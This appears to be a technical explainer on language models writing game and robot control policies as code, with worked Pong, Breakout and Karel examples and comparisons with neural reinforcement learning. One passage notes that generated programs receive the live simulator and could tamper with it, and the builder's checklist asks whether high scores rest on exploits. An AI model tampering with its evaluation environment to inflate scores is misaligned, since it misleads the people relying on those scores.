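# Policies that language models write as code: how they are made, tested and read, compared with neural agents

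## Policies written as code, and why a language model might write them

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot or a computer player in a game, chooses its next action from what it observes. For about a decade, most researchers have stored this rule in the weights of a neural network and used reinforcement learning to adjust the weights by trial and error. A programmatic policy, or code policy, is instead an executable program made of conditions, loops and arithmetic. Engineers have long written such programs by hand, but since 2023 researchers have increasingly used language models to write them. The finished program can run without the language model that wrote it (the authoring model).

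One reason to write policies as code is that people can read them. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Code-Space Response Oracles*, replace neural policies with code because neural policies are hard to debug or trust. The other reason is to reach a working policy with fewer interactions. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, had the coding agent Codex write a policy for DoorKey, a grid puzzle in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door. Codex reached an 80% success rate after 1,789 interactions with the puzzle, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3, a strong neural method, but only Codex could read the puzzle's source code.

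### One game, two policies

The arcade game Pong is small enough to show both kinds of policy. Each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball and scores when the other side misses. The first to 21 wins, so the score of a game lies between −21 and +21. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had a language model write a Pong controller that scored +18. Without its comments and its checks for a missing ball, it comes down to six lines like these:

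```python
def policy(ball, paddle):
    target = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
    gap = target - paddle.y
    if gap > 4: return "down"
    if gap < -4: return "up"
    return "stay"
```

Vertical positions are measured downwards from the top of the screen, and `ball.dy` is the distance the ball moved in the last tick of the game clock. Suppose the ball is at 100 and falling by 3 a tick, with the paddle at 105. The target is 115 and the gap is 10, so the paddle moves down.

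One neural counterpart is the network in a short script published by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, which learns to play Pong from the screen. The script crops and shrinks each frame to 80 by 80 pixels and subtracts the previous frame, leaving 6,400 numbers. A layer of 200 units and one output unit turn these into a probability of moving up rather than down. The network has 200 × 6,400 + 200 = 1,280,200 weights.

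The six-line policy starts from the positions of the ball and the paddle, which separate software, OCAtari, extracts from each frame. The network has to choose a move from the pixels alone, so any comparison of the two policies' sizes or scores has to allow for this difference.

The environment is the world the agent acts in, here the game. Each action brings a new observation and a reward, which is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 otherwise. One game is an episode. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* defines the return as the cumulative reward, R = Σₜ rₜ. Some authors give later rewards less weight by multiplying each rₜ by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, "expected" because games can play out differently. A rollout is one run of a policy in the environment, which the builder uses to score the policy. The record of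 observations, actions and rewards is a trajectory, though NVIDIA's *Key Terminology* notes that many people use "rollout" and "trajectory" interchangeably.

Researchers usually measure sample efficiency in environment steps, the number of interactions with the environment that learning uses. Zhang and colleagues count every step whose result the coding agent could see, including steps in failed attempts, but exclude steps in a final test that the agent never sees. The count also excludes what the model writing the policy learned from its training data before it started on the game.

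The usual neural baseline is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It builds on a simpler method, shown in Karpathy's script, which plays the game, makes actions that came before a won point more probable and those before a lost point less probable, and updates the weights after every ten episodes. PPO keeps training more stable by limiting how much the training objective can gain from changing the policy on any one batch of experience. In the experiments of Ahmed and colleagues, PPO beat the code policy at Pong, but it took 20 million environment steps, compared with 25,312 for the code policy.

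### Readable in which sense?

Karpathy's network is a Python program too. The function that turns a frame into a probability is six lines long, the same length as the controller above. It multiplies the frame by the first set of weights, sets negative results to zero, multiplies by the second set, and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Reading the function reveals nothing about how to play Pong, because everything specific to the game is in the 1.28 million weights. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) argue in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* that a neural network is a program in a language whose commands add layers and nodes, so writing a policy as a program does not guarantee that people can read it. They add that earlier work commonly printed a few programs and claimed that they were interpretable, without a systematic test.

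It therefore matters which sense of "interpretable" someone means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, supplied two that are still in use; *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its models by them. One is simulatability, which means that a person could take the input and the model and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The Pong controller easily meets this standard, but the network, at more than a million multiplications per frame, does not. Lipton also separates the size of a model from the work that one decision takes. A decision tree may have thousands of nodes but use only a dozen for any single decision, so a reader can trace one move and still have little idea of the whole. He concludes that unwieldy rule lists and deep trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

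Lipton's other sense, decomposability, requires each part to have a meaning of its own. A rule can be simulatable without being fully decomposable, as a factory scheduling policy in *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) shows. One of its rules adds up five weighted measurements of the jobs in the queue and, if the total is above zero, gives priority to the largest remaining workload. Anyone with a calculator can follow this rule, and the signs of the weights make sense on inspection, but there is no apparent reason why one weight is 0.79 rather than 0.5.

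A third sense comes from control engineering. Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, argue that people should also be able to modify a policy and clearly understand the consequences. In the Pong controller, the only effect of changing both 4s to 8s is that the paddle can rest further from its target. No single weight in the network corresponds to that tolerance.

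Code can also fail this test. For a simulated running robot, Ahmed and colleagues had the language model write 14 terms with plain meanings, such as forward speed and body pitch, and then used a numerical search to fit the 84 weights that connect the terms to six motors. Each term is readable, but every term affects every motor, so it is nearly impossible to predict how changing one weight would alter the robot's gait.

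### Why programs were hard to find

If six lines can play Pong, it may seem odd that anyone trained networks instead. The trouble was in finding the six lines.

Before language models, researchers mostly searched within a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language made for one kind of task, with few commands and a fixed grammar. The DSL that Bashir and colleagues study, for the strategy game MicroRTS, has loops over the player's units, if-then-else, and commands such as train, build, harvest and attack. A DSL for Pong might allow no more than this, where E is a program, B a test, X a quantity and c any constant:

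```
E → up | down | stay | if B then E else E
B → X > c
X → ball.y | ball.dy | paddle.y | c * X | X + X | X - X
```

Every program in such a language has a syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts nest. The Pong controller's tree has an "if" at the top with three branches below it: the first test, the action "down", and a second "if" with its own test and two actions. A typical search replaces one branch with a newly generated one.

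The number of trees grows exponentially with their size. Twenty symbols make 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, strings of length thirty, and although the grammar rules out most of them, the number of valid ones still multiplies as programs get longer. The choices are also discrete. A network's weights can be adjusted by tiny amounts, in directions given by calculus (the gradient), but there are no intermediate programs between one that says "up" and one that says "down". A small edit can also change a program's behaviour completely. Swapping those two words in the controller makes the paddle move away from the ball.

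In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) describe the space of possible programs as vast and nonsmooth, and consider it impractical to search for the best one without some prior idea of its shape. They supplied that idea by hand, writing a template of standard feedback controllers with switches between them for a simulated racing car. Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), a search guided by a trained neural driver, then filled in the constants and the switching conditions. The search is even harder in a general language like Python because, as Bosio and Mueller point out, a random string of tokens (the fragments of text from which a language model builds its output) will almost surely not run.

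### What a language model supplies

One reason to use a language model is that it supplies the missing prior over programs. Language models learn from large amounts of human-written code, so the programs they write tend to be short, conventional and runnable. In Ahmed and colleagues' formal description, the model provides both the probability distribution over Python policies and the samples from it.

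Bosio and Mueller used an open model with 15 billion parameters and generated on the order of 10,000 programs per run to find a good controller for swinging up a pendulum. The best one was a single if-else statement. Two years later, Ahmed and colleagues reached +18 at Pong after seven calls to their language model, and none of its programs failed to parse or crashed in 360 episodes of Atari games. The tasks and search procedures differ too much for this comparison to measure progress in the models. Even 10,000 programs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

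Language models also contain knowledge of the domain. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) gave a language model Python descriptions of the states, actions and reward, but not the rules for how the environment changes. Its policies matched or beat the best neural baseline in 15 of 19 environments, including insulin dosing, pandemic lockdowns and motorway merging, all of which people have written about extensively.

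To test the model without prior knowledge of the environment, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill generated random grid worlds that could not have been in its training data. The model could still draw on general knowledge of what kind of solution to try. It wrote policies that estimate how the world responds to actions and then run a textbook planning method, such as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, at every step. These policies did as well as the neural methods, although both failed on two of the five worlds. On simulated robots controlled by joint torques, the model's policies did worse than the neural methods. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's explanation is that the approach works best when the actions can be reasoned about in ordinary language, which is hard to do with torques.

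A language model can also read the trajectory of a lost game as text and look for what went wrong, whereas PPO learns from the loss through the rewards attached to its actions. In the Pong run of Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier controller aimed at the ball's current position and held the paddle still whenever it was within 8 pixels of that position. In the worked example above, with the ball at 100 and the paddle at 105, the paddle would not have moved. This controller scored −8, and the log recorded the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The model's next version aimed five ticks ahead and halved the tolerance, and the score in the following episode was +18. These are single episodes, so luck may account for part of the jump, but anyone can check the diagnosis against the log.

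### Four uses of a language model that are easy to confuse

A language model can do more for an agent than write its policy. It can choose every action itself, for example by answering "up" when given the positions in Pong. ReAct, a well-known prompting method, works this way. The model can also write the reward function, such as a bonus for keeping the paddle level with the ball, which reinforcement learning then uses to train a neural network. Eureka is the usual example, and the policy it produces is neural even if the reward code is readable. Finally, the model can write a program that simulates the environment, such as one that predicts where the ball will go. WorldCoder takes this approach, and a planner tries out actions in the program before each real move.

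The language model can also write the rule that picks the action. This fourth use goes back to *Code as Policies* (Liang et al., 2023), in which a language model turned plain English instructions into robot programs. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls it programmatic policy generation, and it is the only use covered below.

Ahmed and colleagues timed one representative of each arrangement, with a PPO network standing in for the neural policy that reward-writing would produce:

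| What the language model produces | What picks each action | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| The action | The language model | 1.29 s |
| A reward function | A trained neural network | 76.5 µs (PPO) |
| A model of the environment | A planner using that model | 46 ms |
| The policy | The program | 11.4 µs |

An Atari console draws 60 frames a second, so a language model that acts directly would miss about 77 frames while choosing a single move. Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless expect planners to do better on tasks that need long lookahead. The distinction between code policies and planners is also less sharp than the table suggests, since the grid-world policies of Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill contain a planner in their code.

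### The builder's decisions

Someone who has to build a code policy, or decide whether to trust one, faces roughly these decisions in this order:

1. What to show the authoring model at the start, and what to feed back after a failed rollout.
2. Whether to search a DSL or let the model write in a general language, and what should steer the search.
3. Whether to revise one program or keep a population of rivals.
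4. Which parts, numerical constants above all, to leave to enumeration or numerical search.
5. Whether the program may call learned components, for example to find objects in an image.
6. Whether to train a neural agent first and turn it into code.
7. What return to demand, and at what cost, compared with a neural agent.
8. How to find out whether a high score rests on an exploit or a memorised answer.
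9. Who has to read and edit the program, and how to test that they can.
10. How much it matters that nobody can read the model that wrote it.
11. Whether to stop at a single controller or attempt a large autonomous agent.

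## Writing a policy and revising it from its failures

The simplest way to get a code policy is to ask a language model for one, run it, and send back a record of what went wrong. In outline:

```
description = observations, actions, reward
program = model(description)
repeat until the budget runs out:
    check that the program runs; if not, send back the error
    play several episodes and record them
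    keep a copy if this is the best score so far
    program = model(description, program, scores, record)
return the best copy
```

Only the program changes from round to round. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026), which applies this loop to simulated fluid flow, keeps the simulator, the reward and the controls fixed and lets the coding agent edit only the controller's source code. A neural agent would face the same problem, so only the form of the policy and the search method differ.

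### Describing the task

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) includes complete prompts. For Gathering, a game in which ten agents collect apples on a grid, the prompt lists the eight numbered actions, every variable the program may read, and some ready-made functions, such as a search for the shortest path to the nearest apple. It also requires the answer to be a function that takes the state and the agent's number and returns an action, and it includes a short working example. The instruction itself is one sentence asking for a policy that maximizes the reward per agent.

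Errors in the description can pass into the program. Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise Atari controllers. Their description of Pong swapped the names of two actions, labelling action 2 "down" although it moves the paddle up. The program returns numbers rather than names, so it still won by the maximum of 21 points, but its code has the comment "Move down" beside the line that moves the paddle up.

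The builder also has to choose the form of the observations. An object list gives the name, position, size and velocity of each thing on the screen, and a program can use these directly. *OCAtari* (2023) supplies such lists for Atari games, but in most other settings someone has to write or train a detector first.

In the blog post *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, write a controller for the game Breakout. Codex spent its first 9,532 environment steps testing the actions and working out which of the console's 128 bytes of memory held the positions of the ball and paddle. These bytes are exact but unlabelled, and a physical robot has no equivalent of them.

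Pixels are available in any video game, and neural agents usually start from them too, but a program that reads pixels needs its own code for finding objects. This is fairly easy in Breakout because the objects' colours stand out against the background, but the ball, the paddle and the top row of bricks are the same red, so the program must tell them apart by position or size. In Weng's runs on 57 Atari games, programs that read pixels did at least as well at the median as programs that read memory.

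Policies are usually written in Python because models write it fluently and it has libraries for geometry and search. A domain-specific language (DSL) excludes invalid programs and keeps the rest short, but it also excludes any strategy that its grammar cannot express. Gallego takes a middle course, using ordinary Python with a fixed set of helper functions and banning all other imports. However, the programs receive the live simulator, which they could tamper with.

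Many builders also supply a starting program. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) creates one by recording an agent's attempt at a computer task, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A converter then turns the agent's clicks into a program, replacing screen coordinates with descriptions of the buttons. Kuang and colleagues instead write a skeleton of empty or very simple functions, each with a comment explaining its purpose.

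Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, tested how much the skeleton matters, though on programs that train prediction models rather than play games. They entered two contests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Some runs started from a single function and others from a chain of separate functions, with equivalent instructions. In the contest to predict house prices, the best single-function run beat 75.6% of the entries on the leaderboard, compared with 54.6% for the best chain. In the other contest, Spaceship Titanic, the chain did better, beating 86.6% of entries compared with 72.7% for the single function.

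The Spaceship Titanic gap is smaller than it looks. The accuracies were 80.43% and 80.00%, and the averages over five runs were almost identical. The house-price gap also appeared in the averages, so the skeleton probably mattered there. A builder can't tell from either result which skeleton to choose for a new task.

### Checking, running and keeping the best

Before a full evaluation, Gallego's system parses each program, rejects dangerous operations such as file or network access, and runs it for 50 steps. If the program fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to three attempts in all.

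Because a program's score varies between episodes and a model's programs vary in quality, a reliable evaluation needs several of each. Gallego tests each program on five random seeds (numbers that fix the chance events in a game) and repeats the whole procedure three times. In Cleanup, a harder game described below, the first drafts by Gemini 3.1 Pro scored from −2.32 to 1.28.

This spread is a reason to ask for several programs. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), several model "developers" wrote programs that play games from the screen, either working independently or reviewing each other's work midway. With the same limits on tokens and submissions, the independent developers reached higher best scores, although seeing a rival's results sometimes helped a developer that was stuck.

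Ahmed and colleagues found that revisions often make a policy worse, so it is important to keep the best version. This requires a score to rank the versions. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* uses two automatic judges instead of a reward during revision, and returns the last version if no version passes. If the program cannot run in the environment, the model can compare the program's choices with recorded ones, as Zhang and colleagues do when only a dataset of past behaviour is available.

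The best of twenty scores on the same few episodes usually overstates how good the program is. Nie and colleagues saw a related effect in their Kaggle runs, where later revisions fitted the training data better and new data worse. Zhang and colleagues guard against this with a hidden final test.

Programs also tend to grow. Kuang and colleagues' Pong controller grew from 49 lines to 131. In the 57-game runs, Weng told Codex to simplify the code after every new best score and to keep the simpler version only if the score didn't drop.

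### A Breakout controller, from 99 to 864 points

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play and knock out a wall of bricks. Clearing the first wall brings the score to 432, and clearing the second brings it to the maximum of 864.

Weng first asked Codex only for a strategy that solves Breakout, and the result was mediocre. Weng could not tell from a low score whether the action numbers, the ball detector, the test or the strategy was at fault. Weng then asked Codex to maintain the whole process: probe the actions, write detectors, play full episodes, log every trial, make videos, inspect the failures and edit the program.

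Codex found the ball, paddle and bricks in the screen images and used their positions to identify the right bytes of memory. Its first controller predicted where the ball would land and scored 99. For the next version, which scored 387, the log notes only that it had no "tunnel offset", presumably a deliberate displacement of the paddle meant to dig a channel through the bricks. In condensed form, the aiming rule was now:

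```python
if vy > 0.1 and ball_y <= paddle_y:       # falling, not yet past the paddle
    t = (paddle_y - ball_y) / vy          # steps until it lands
    target = bounce(ball_x + vx * t)
else:
    target = ball_x + 6 * vx
```

`vx` and `vy` are the ball's horizontal and vertical speeds, and `bounce` reflects the predicted path at the side walls. Suppose the ball is at x = 120, 90 pixels above the paddle, and moves 2 pixels right and 3 down per step. It will reach the paddle's height in 30 steps, and a straight line would take it to x = 180. With a wall at x = 152, the ball travels the last 28 pixels back to the left, so the target is x = 124.

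At 387 points the controller was returning the ball reliably, but the ball had settled into a repeating path that hit no more bricks. Someone looking only at the score might have kept improving the paddle's accuracy. Codex looked at the video and the last few dozen steps of the log, found the loop, and added a deliberate error to the aim:

```python
offset = 0
if steps_without_reward >= 1024:
    offset = [12, -12, 6, -6][n % 4]      # n rises every 256 steps
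# the landing prediction becomes: bounce(...) + offset
```

The ball's rebound angle depends on where it hits the paddle, so catching it a few pixels off-centre sends it in a new direction. The score rose to 507.

The next failure involved fast balls near the bottom of the screen. Once the ball dropped below the height used in the first condition, the program switched to the last line of the aiming rule and aimed six steps ahead, which carried the paddle too far. Codex inserted a case between the two:

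```python
elif vy >= 3:
    target = ball_x + 3 * vx
```

For a ball at x = 80 moving 4 pixels right per step, the change shifts the target from 104 to 92. The change raised the score from 507 to 839.

The last 25 points took many experiments, most of which made no difference. The remaining fault lay in the earlier fix for loops. With few bricks left, the offset was still pulling the paddle aside when the ball was about to land. Codex made the offset fade over the last eight steps of the ball's descent, and also corrected for a one-step delay in the paddle's movement:

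```python
if score >= 432:
    offset = offset * min(t / 8, 1)
    if ball_y >= 170 and last_move == "right": paddle_x += 2
    if ball_y >= 170 and last_move == "left":  paddle_x -= 2
```

An offset of 12 pixels shrinks to 3 when the ball is two steps away. The finished controller scored 864 in each of three episodes.

Each change after 387 addresses a fault visible in a recording, which is the best evidence that Codex was diagnosing failures rather than guessing. The scores are weaker evidence of how much each change helped, because Weng's commands for reproducing 387, 507 and 839 each play a single episode with the same seed, and Codex itself wrote the experiment reports.

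Codex then replaced the code that read bytes from memory with code that finds the paddle, ball and bricks in the image, and kept the rest of the controller. The image version scored 310, then 428. It reached 864 after seven episodes and 14,504 environment steps, once Codex had made the offset fade throughout the game rather than only after 432 points.

The 14,504 steps were used only to adapt an existing controller to image input, and Weng warns against reading them as the total needed to learn Breakout from images. The landing prediction, the escape from loops and the fading offset all came from the memory version, which had already used 43,303 steps when it scored 387.

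### When opposite faults give the same score

Codex had videos and logs to work from. Gallego tested how much a model gains from seeing a few summary numbers in addition to the score, using two games in which individual interest conflicts with the common good.

In Gathering, the agents can share the apples or use a beam to knock rivals out for 25 steps. In Cleanup, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean. An agent loses 1 point each time it fires a cleaning beam and gains 1 for each apple it picks, and even agents that never clean can pick apples. All ten agents run the same program.

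After writing a first draft, the model revised it three times. In one condition it received its previous code and the average reward per agent. In the other it also received four social metrics with their definitions:

- Efficiency is the reward that all agents together earn per step, U = (1/H) Σᵢ Rᵢ, where Rᵢ is agent i's return and H is the 1,000 steps of an episode.
- Equality is E = 1 − Σᵢⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ) for N agents, which equals 1 when everyone earns the same.
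- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect rewards, so it is low if the apples run out early.
- Peace is the average number of agents still in play.

In both conditions the instruction was to maximize the reward per agent. These are the average efficiencies:

| Game | Model | First draft | Revised with score only | Revised with score and social metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
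| Gathering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Cleanup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Cleanup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |

Efficiency is the average reward multiplied by a constant, so it gave the model no new information. Any improvement must have come from the other three metrics or from the definitions. Together, these made almost no difference in Gathering, but they raised Gemini's result in Cleanup by 54%.

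Gallego's explanation is "feedback aliasing", in which different faults produce the same score. In Cleanup, the total reward first rises with the number of cleaners and then falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five cleaners are ideal and that three and seven both yield an efficiency of 1.8. A model given only that score has no basis for choosing between adding cleaners and removing them. The extra metrics provide one, because sustainability drops with three cleaners, when pollution stops the apples growing, and equality drops with seven, when many agents clean while a few collect the apples. According to Gallego, Gathering has no such ambiguity because the main task there is to keep the agents out of each other's way.

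The programs partly fit this account. One written from scores alone allowed only four of the ten agents to clean, each starting at its own fixed level of pollution (15%, 20%, 40% or 45%). One written with the social metrics assigned more cleaners as pollution rose. But it also searched for the position from which the beam would remove the most waste, so some of the gain may come from better aim rather than the number of cleaners. Each condition also had only three runs, and the ranges of Gemini's scores overlap (1.16 to 2.57 without the metrics, 1.44 to 3.49 with them).

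Gallego also tried revising the prompt instead of the program, using an automatic prompt optimizer called GEPA with a similar computing budget. This reached 0.77 in Cleanup, much lower than the 1.79 from revising the program. The fair comparison is with 1.79 rather than 2.75 because GEPA received only the score.

### How much of a game to show

A recording of play can show more than summary numbers, but it may not fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Kuang and colleagues ran into this limit with Trace, a framework that records which function produced each value during a run so that a language model can follow a bad result back to the code that caused it.

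The builder marks the functions that the model may rewrite. In Pong, one function predicted where the ball would reach the paddle and the other chose the action. At first, the predictor just returned the ball's current height, and the other function moved the paddle up or down at random. After each rollout, the model received the recording, the code and a sentence or two of feedback, and rewrote the functions. The best program, written after 11 rounds, calculated how the ball would bounce off the top and bottom walls.

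The recordings supplied facts that the description left out. In a test on Breakout, Kuang and colleagues did not include the position of the right-hand wall in the description. One recording showed the ball moving right at x = 152 and, one step later, moving left at x = 146, and the model wrote a wall at x = 152 into the program.

To fit the context window, they cut the recordings to 400 steps in Pong, 300 in Breakout and 15 in Space Invaders, whereas a full evaluation ran for about 4,000. Such short recordings can miss problems that appear later in a game. In Breakout, the upper bricks send the ball back faster, so a controller revised only on the opening has had no practice with these faster balls.

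To fix this, they added the score from a full game, along with advice that depended on that score. For example, if a Pong program scored between 0 and 19, the advice was to improve the paddle's position. The best Pong score was 7 with feedback from the short recordings alone and 21 with the additions. Because both were added at once, the experiment does not show which of them helped.

The programs scored 21 at Pong, 353 at Breakout and 1,200 at Space Invaders after 36 to 91 minutes of optimization. Public PPO results for the same games were 19, 443 and 939 after two to six hours. Nie and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, later gave neural agents the same object lists as the code policies on eight games. The code policies reached their best scores in a median of 8 minutes, compared with 219 for PPO, but their median score was 44, compared with PPO's 108, on a scale where random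 play is 0 and human play is 100.

On the same eight games, Nie and colleagues had the model revise the program after seeing either a single action and its immediate reward or a recording of between 25 and 400 steps. The longer recordings gave better results in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, while the single steps did better in Freeway, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest.

Nie and colleagues suggest that longer recordings help where actions have delayed consequences, as when a player has to dodge and shoot at the same time. The success of single-step recordings is harder to explain. With 20 or 30 revisions per run, the model saw at most 30 recorded actions, so much of the content of those programs probably came from the written description and the model's prior knowledge of the games.

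A builder can also show several short recordings instead of a long one. Nie and colleagues estimate the length of the prompt as

C ≈ c_code + B (c_task + c_step L),

where B is the number of recordings, L is the number of steps in each, and the three constants are the tokens needed for the program, for introducing each recording and for each step. If a step takes 100 tokens, one recording of 400 steps and two of 200 both cost about 40,000 tokens. The two short ones cover more situations, and the long one shows more of what follows from each action.

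The best division may also depend on the starting program. Nie and colleagues varied both while revising the code around a language-model agent that works in a computer terminal. With one recording per revision, showing half of the recording instead of a tenth lowered the score of a single-file program from 0.533 to 0.467, but raised the score of a program split into modules from 0.400 to 0.600. Each score comes from 15 tasks, so the single-file program completed one fewer task and the modular program completed three more.

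These experiments put a recording of preset length in the prompt. The Atari runs are also from early 2025 and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A coding agent with file access can store whole games and open only the part it needs, as Codex did when it traced the Breakout loop to the last few dozen steps of an episode.

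## Searching a policy language with neural guidance, a learned program space or a language model

Codex and the other models described so far wrote every revision themselves. An automatic search can make the revisions instead, trying up to hundreds of thousands of small edits and running each edited program to score it. These searches work in a domain-specific language (DSL), so every edited program is valid, but very few of the edits improve the policy. Researchers have tried to find improvements more often by having the search imitate a neural network, by learning a continuous representation of the program space, and by starting from programs written by a language model.

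### Imitating a neural driver

Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), which Verma and colleagues applied to a simulated racing car, first trains a neural driver and then looks for a program that acts like it. For a set H of recorded moments h, the distance between the program e and the neural driver N is

d(e, N) = Σₕ ‖e(h) − N(h)‖.

If the driver steers by 0.10 and −0.20 at two moments and the program steers by 0.15 and −0.10, the distance is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. Reducing this distance is easier than raising the return, because each recorded moment shows what the program should have done, while the return combines every decision in a lap into one number.

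A good driver's recordings contain few bad situations, such as heading for a wall, but a half-finished program soon gets into them. NDPS therefore drives a lap with the current program, works out what the neural driver would have done at each moment, and adds these moments to H. In each round, it lists programs with a structure similar to the current one's and fits their constants by numerical search.

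The resulting program took 61.56 seconds per lap on the easier of two tracks, compared with 54.27 for the neural driver and 127.09 for a program found without using the neural driver. On the harder track, the program took 158.87 seconds and the neural driver 109.66, while twelve hours of searching without the neural driver, the most allowed, produced no program that could finish the race. The NDPS programs also completed all four unfamiliar tracks on which Verma and colleagues tested them, while the neural drivers crashed on all four.

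NDPS also relied on a hand-written template of feedback controllers, and failed on both tracks when the template was removed. With the template but no if-statements, it lost only 0.04 seconds per lap on the easier track, so the standard controller that the researchers had supplied apparently provided most of the skill needed there.

### Karel and DoorKey

Much of the later work uses Karel, a small language for teaching programming, in which a robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, give its grammar, which in simplified notation is:

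```
S → while C: S | if C: S | if C: S else: S
  | repeat n times: S | S S | A              (n from 0 to 19)
C → P | not P
P → frontIsClear | leftIsClear | rightIsClear
  | markersPresent | noMarkersPresent
A → move | turnLeft | turnRight | putMarker | pickMarker
```

S is a statement, C a condition, P a perception and A an action. The robot can sense only its own cell and any walls in front of or beside it. The language has no variables, so a program's only memory is the line it has reached and the counter in any repeat loop.

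Researchers commonly test on ten Karel tasks, of which DoorKey is among the hardest. The grid has a left room of 6 by 3 cells and a right room of 6 by 2, with a wall between them. The robot starts in the left room and has to find a marker that serves as the key. Picking it up earns 0.5 and opens the wall. The robot earns the other 0.5 by putting a marker on the goal in the right room. A program that collects the key and then wanders about scores the same as one that stops a single cell short of the goal, so the score gives a search very little to follow in the second half. (Zhang and colleagues' DoorKey, which Codex solved, is a different puzzle in which the agent has to open the door itself.)

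### A learned map of programs

Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced LEAPS in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*. LEAPS searches a learned continuous space instead of editing programs directly. To build this space, they first generated a large set of random Karel programs by applying the rules of the grammar with fixed probabilities (*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, 2025). They then trained two neural networks on these programs. One turns a program into a list of numbers, which is a point in the latent program space, and the other turns any such point back into a program. Part of the training objective, the behaviour loss, encourages programs that behave alike to lie close together, in the hope that a search could move through the space in small steps.

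To find a policy for a task, LEAPS uses the cross-entropy method:

1. Sample a batch of points around the current centre.
2. Decode each point into a program.
3. Run the programs and record their returns.
4. Move the centre towards the points whose programs did best, and repeat.

In the version that Liu and colleagues ran on DoorKey, each batch has 32 points and the new centre is the average of the best 3. The search stops when the average return of the best 3 no longer rises.

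HPRL (2023) extends LEAPS to more complicated behaviour by composing programs. It uses reinforcement learning to train another network to choose up to five points in the latent space, one after another, and the robot runs the decoded programs in that order.

### Editing the syntax tree directly

Plain hill climbing needs no trained networks. It picks a random node in the program's syntax tree, replaces everything below it with a newly generated piece, and runs the result. If the return is higher, the edited program becomes the current one. The search stops after k edits in a row fail to raise the return, and can then restart from another program.

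For example, in the Karel task TopOff, the robot starts at the left end of the bottom row, facing along it, and has to put one extra marker on every marker in that row. The return is the fraction of markers that it tops off. Suppose the current program is this:

```python
while frontIsClear():
    if markersPresent():
        turnLeft()
    move()
```

At the first marker the robot turns away from the row, so the return is 0. One possible mutation replaces the node `turnLeft` with `putMarker`:

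```
while
├─ frontIsClear
└─ body
   ├─ if
   │  ├─ markersPresent
   │  └─ turnLeft   →   putMarker
   └─ move
```

The robot now tops off every marker except any in the last cell, because the loop ends before that cell is checked. If the row has four markers and one is in that cell, the return rises from 0 to 0.75. A later mutation could add the missing check after the loop.

The chance of this exact mutation is 1/8 × 0.2 × 0.1, or one in 400. The tree has eight nodes, counting the root. With the probabilities that Liu and colleagues use, a new statement is a single action 20% of the time, and 10% of those actions are `putMarker`.

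Even so, Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, found that searching the syntax trees gave significantly better results than LEAPS and HPRL. To find out why, they compared the two spaces on the behaviour loss, which only the latent space was trained to reduce, and found similar values. Small edits to a program therefore preserved its behaviour about as well as small moves in the latent space did.

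Searches in the latent space were more likely than in the other space to stop at a local maximum, a program that scores higher than all the neighbours tried but is not the best overall. Placing similar programs together does not guarantee that a path of rising returns leads to a good program. The result applies only to the latent spaces of LEAPS and HPRL, so a better latent space might exist, but it removed the main reason for training those two.

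*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) continued the work on learned guidance by training a decision transformer, a neural sequence model, on the 50,000 random programs from the LEAPS project. The model found Karel programs about as good as those LEAPS found, while trying fewer candidates. But LEAPS is now a weak baseline, and this comparison does not show whether the model would beat hill climbing.

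### Starting from a language model's programs

Hill climbing normally starts from a random program. LLM-GS, by Liu and colleagues, starts the search from programs written by GPT-4 Turbo, which is not used after that.

Its prompt has a fixed part and a part that changes with the task. The fixed part describes the grid, the five actions and the five perceptions, and gives a table for converting Python into Karel. It also forbids Python features that Karel lacks, such as variables, extra functions, `and`, `or` and `break`. The task part gives the task's name, map, starting position, goal and reward. For DoorKey, this part states that picking up the marker in the left room opens a door, but gives no advice on how to search a room. The model must then write one short Python program and translate it into Karel.

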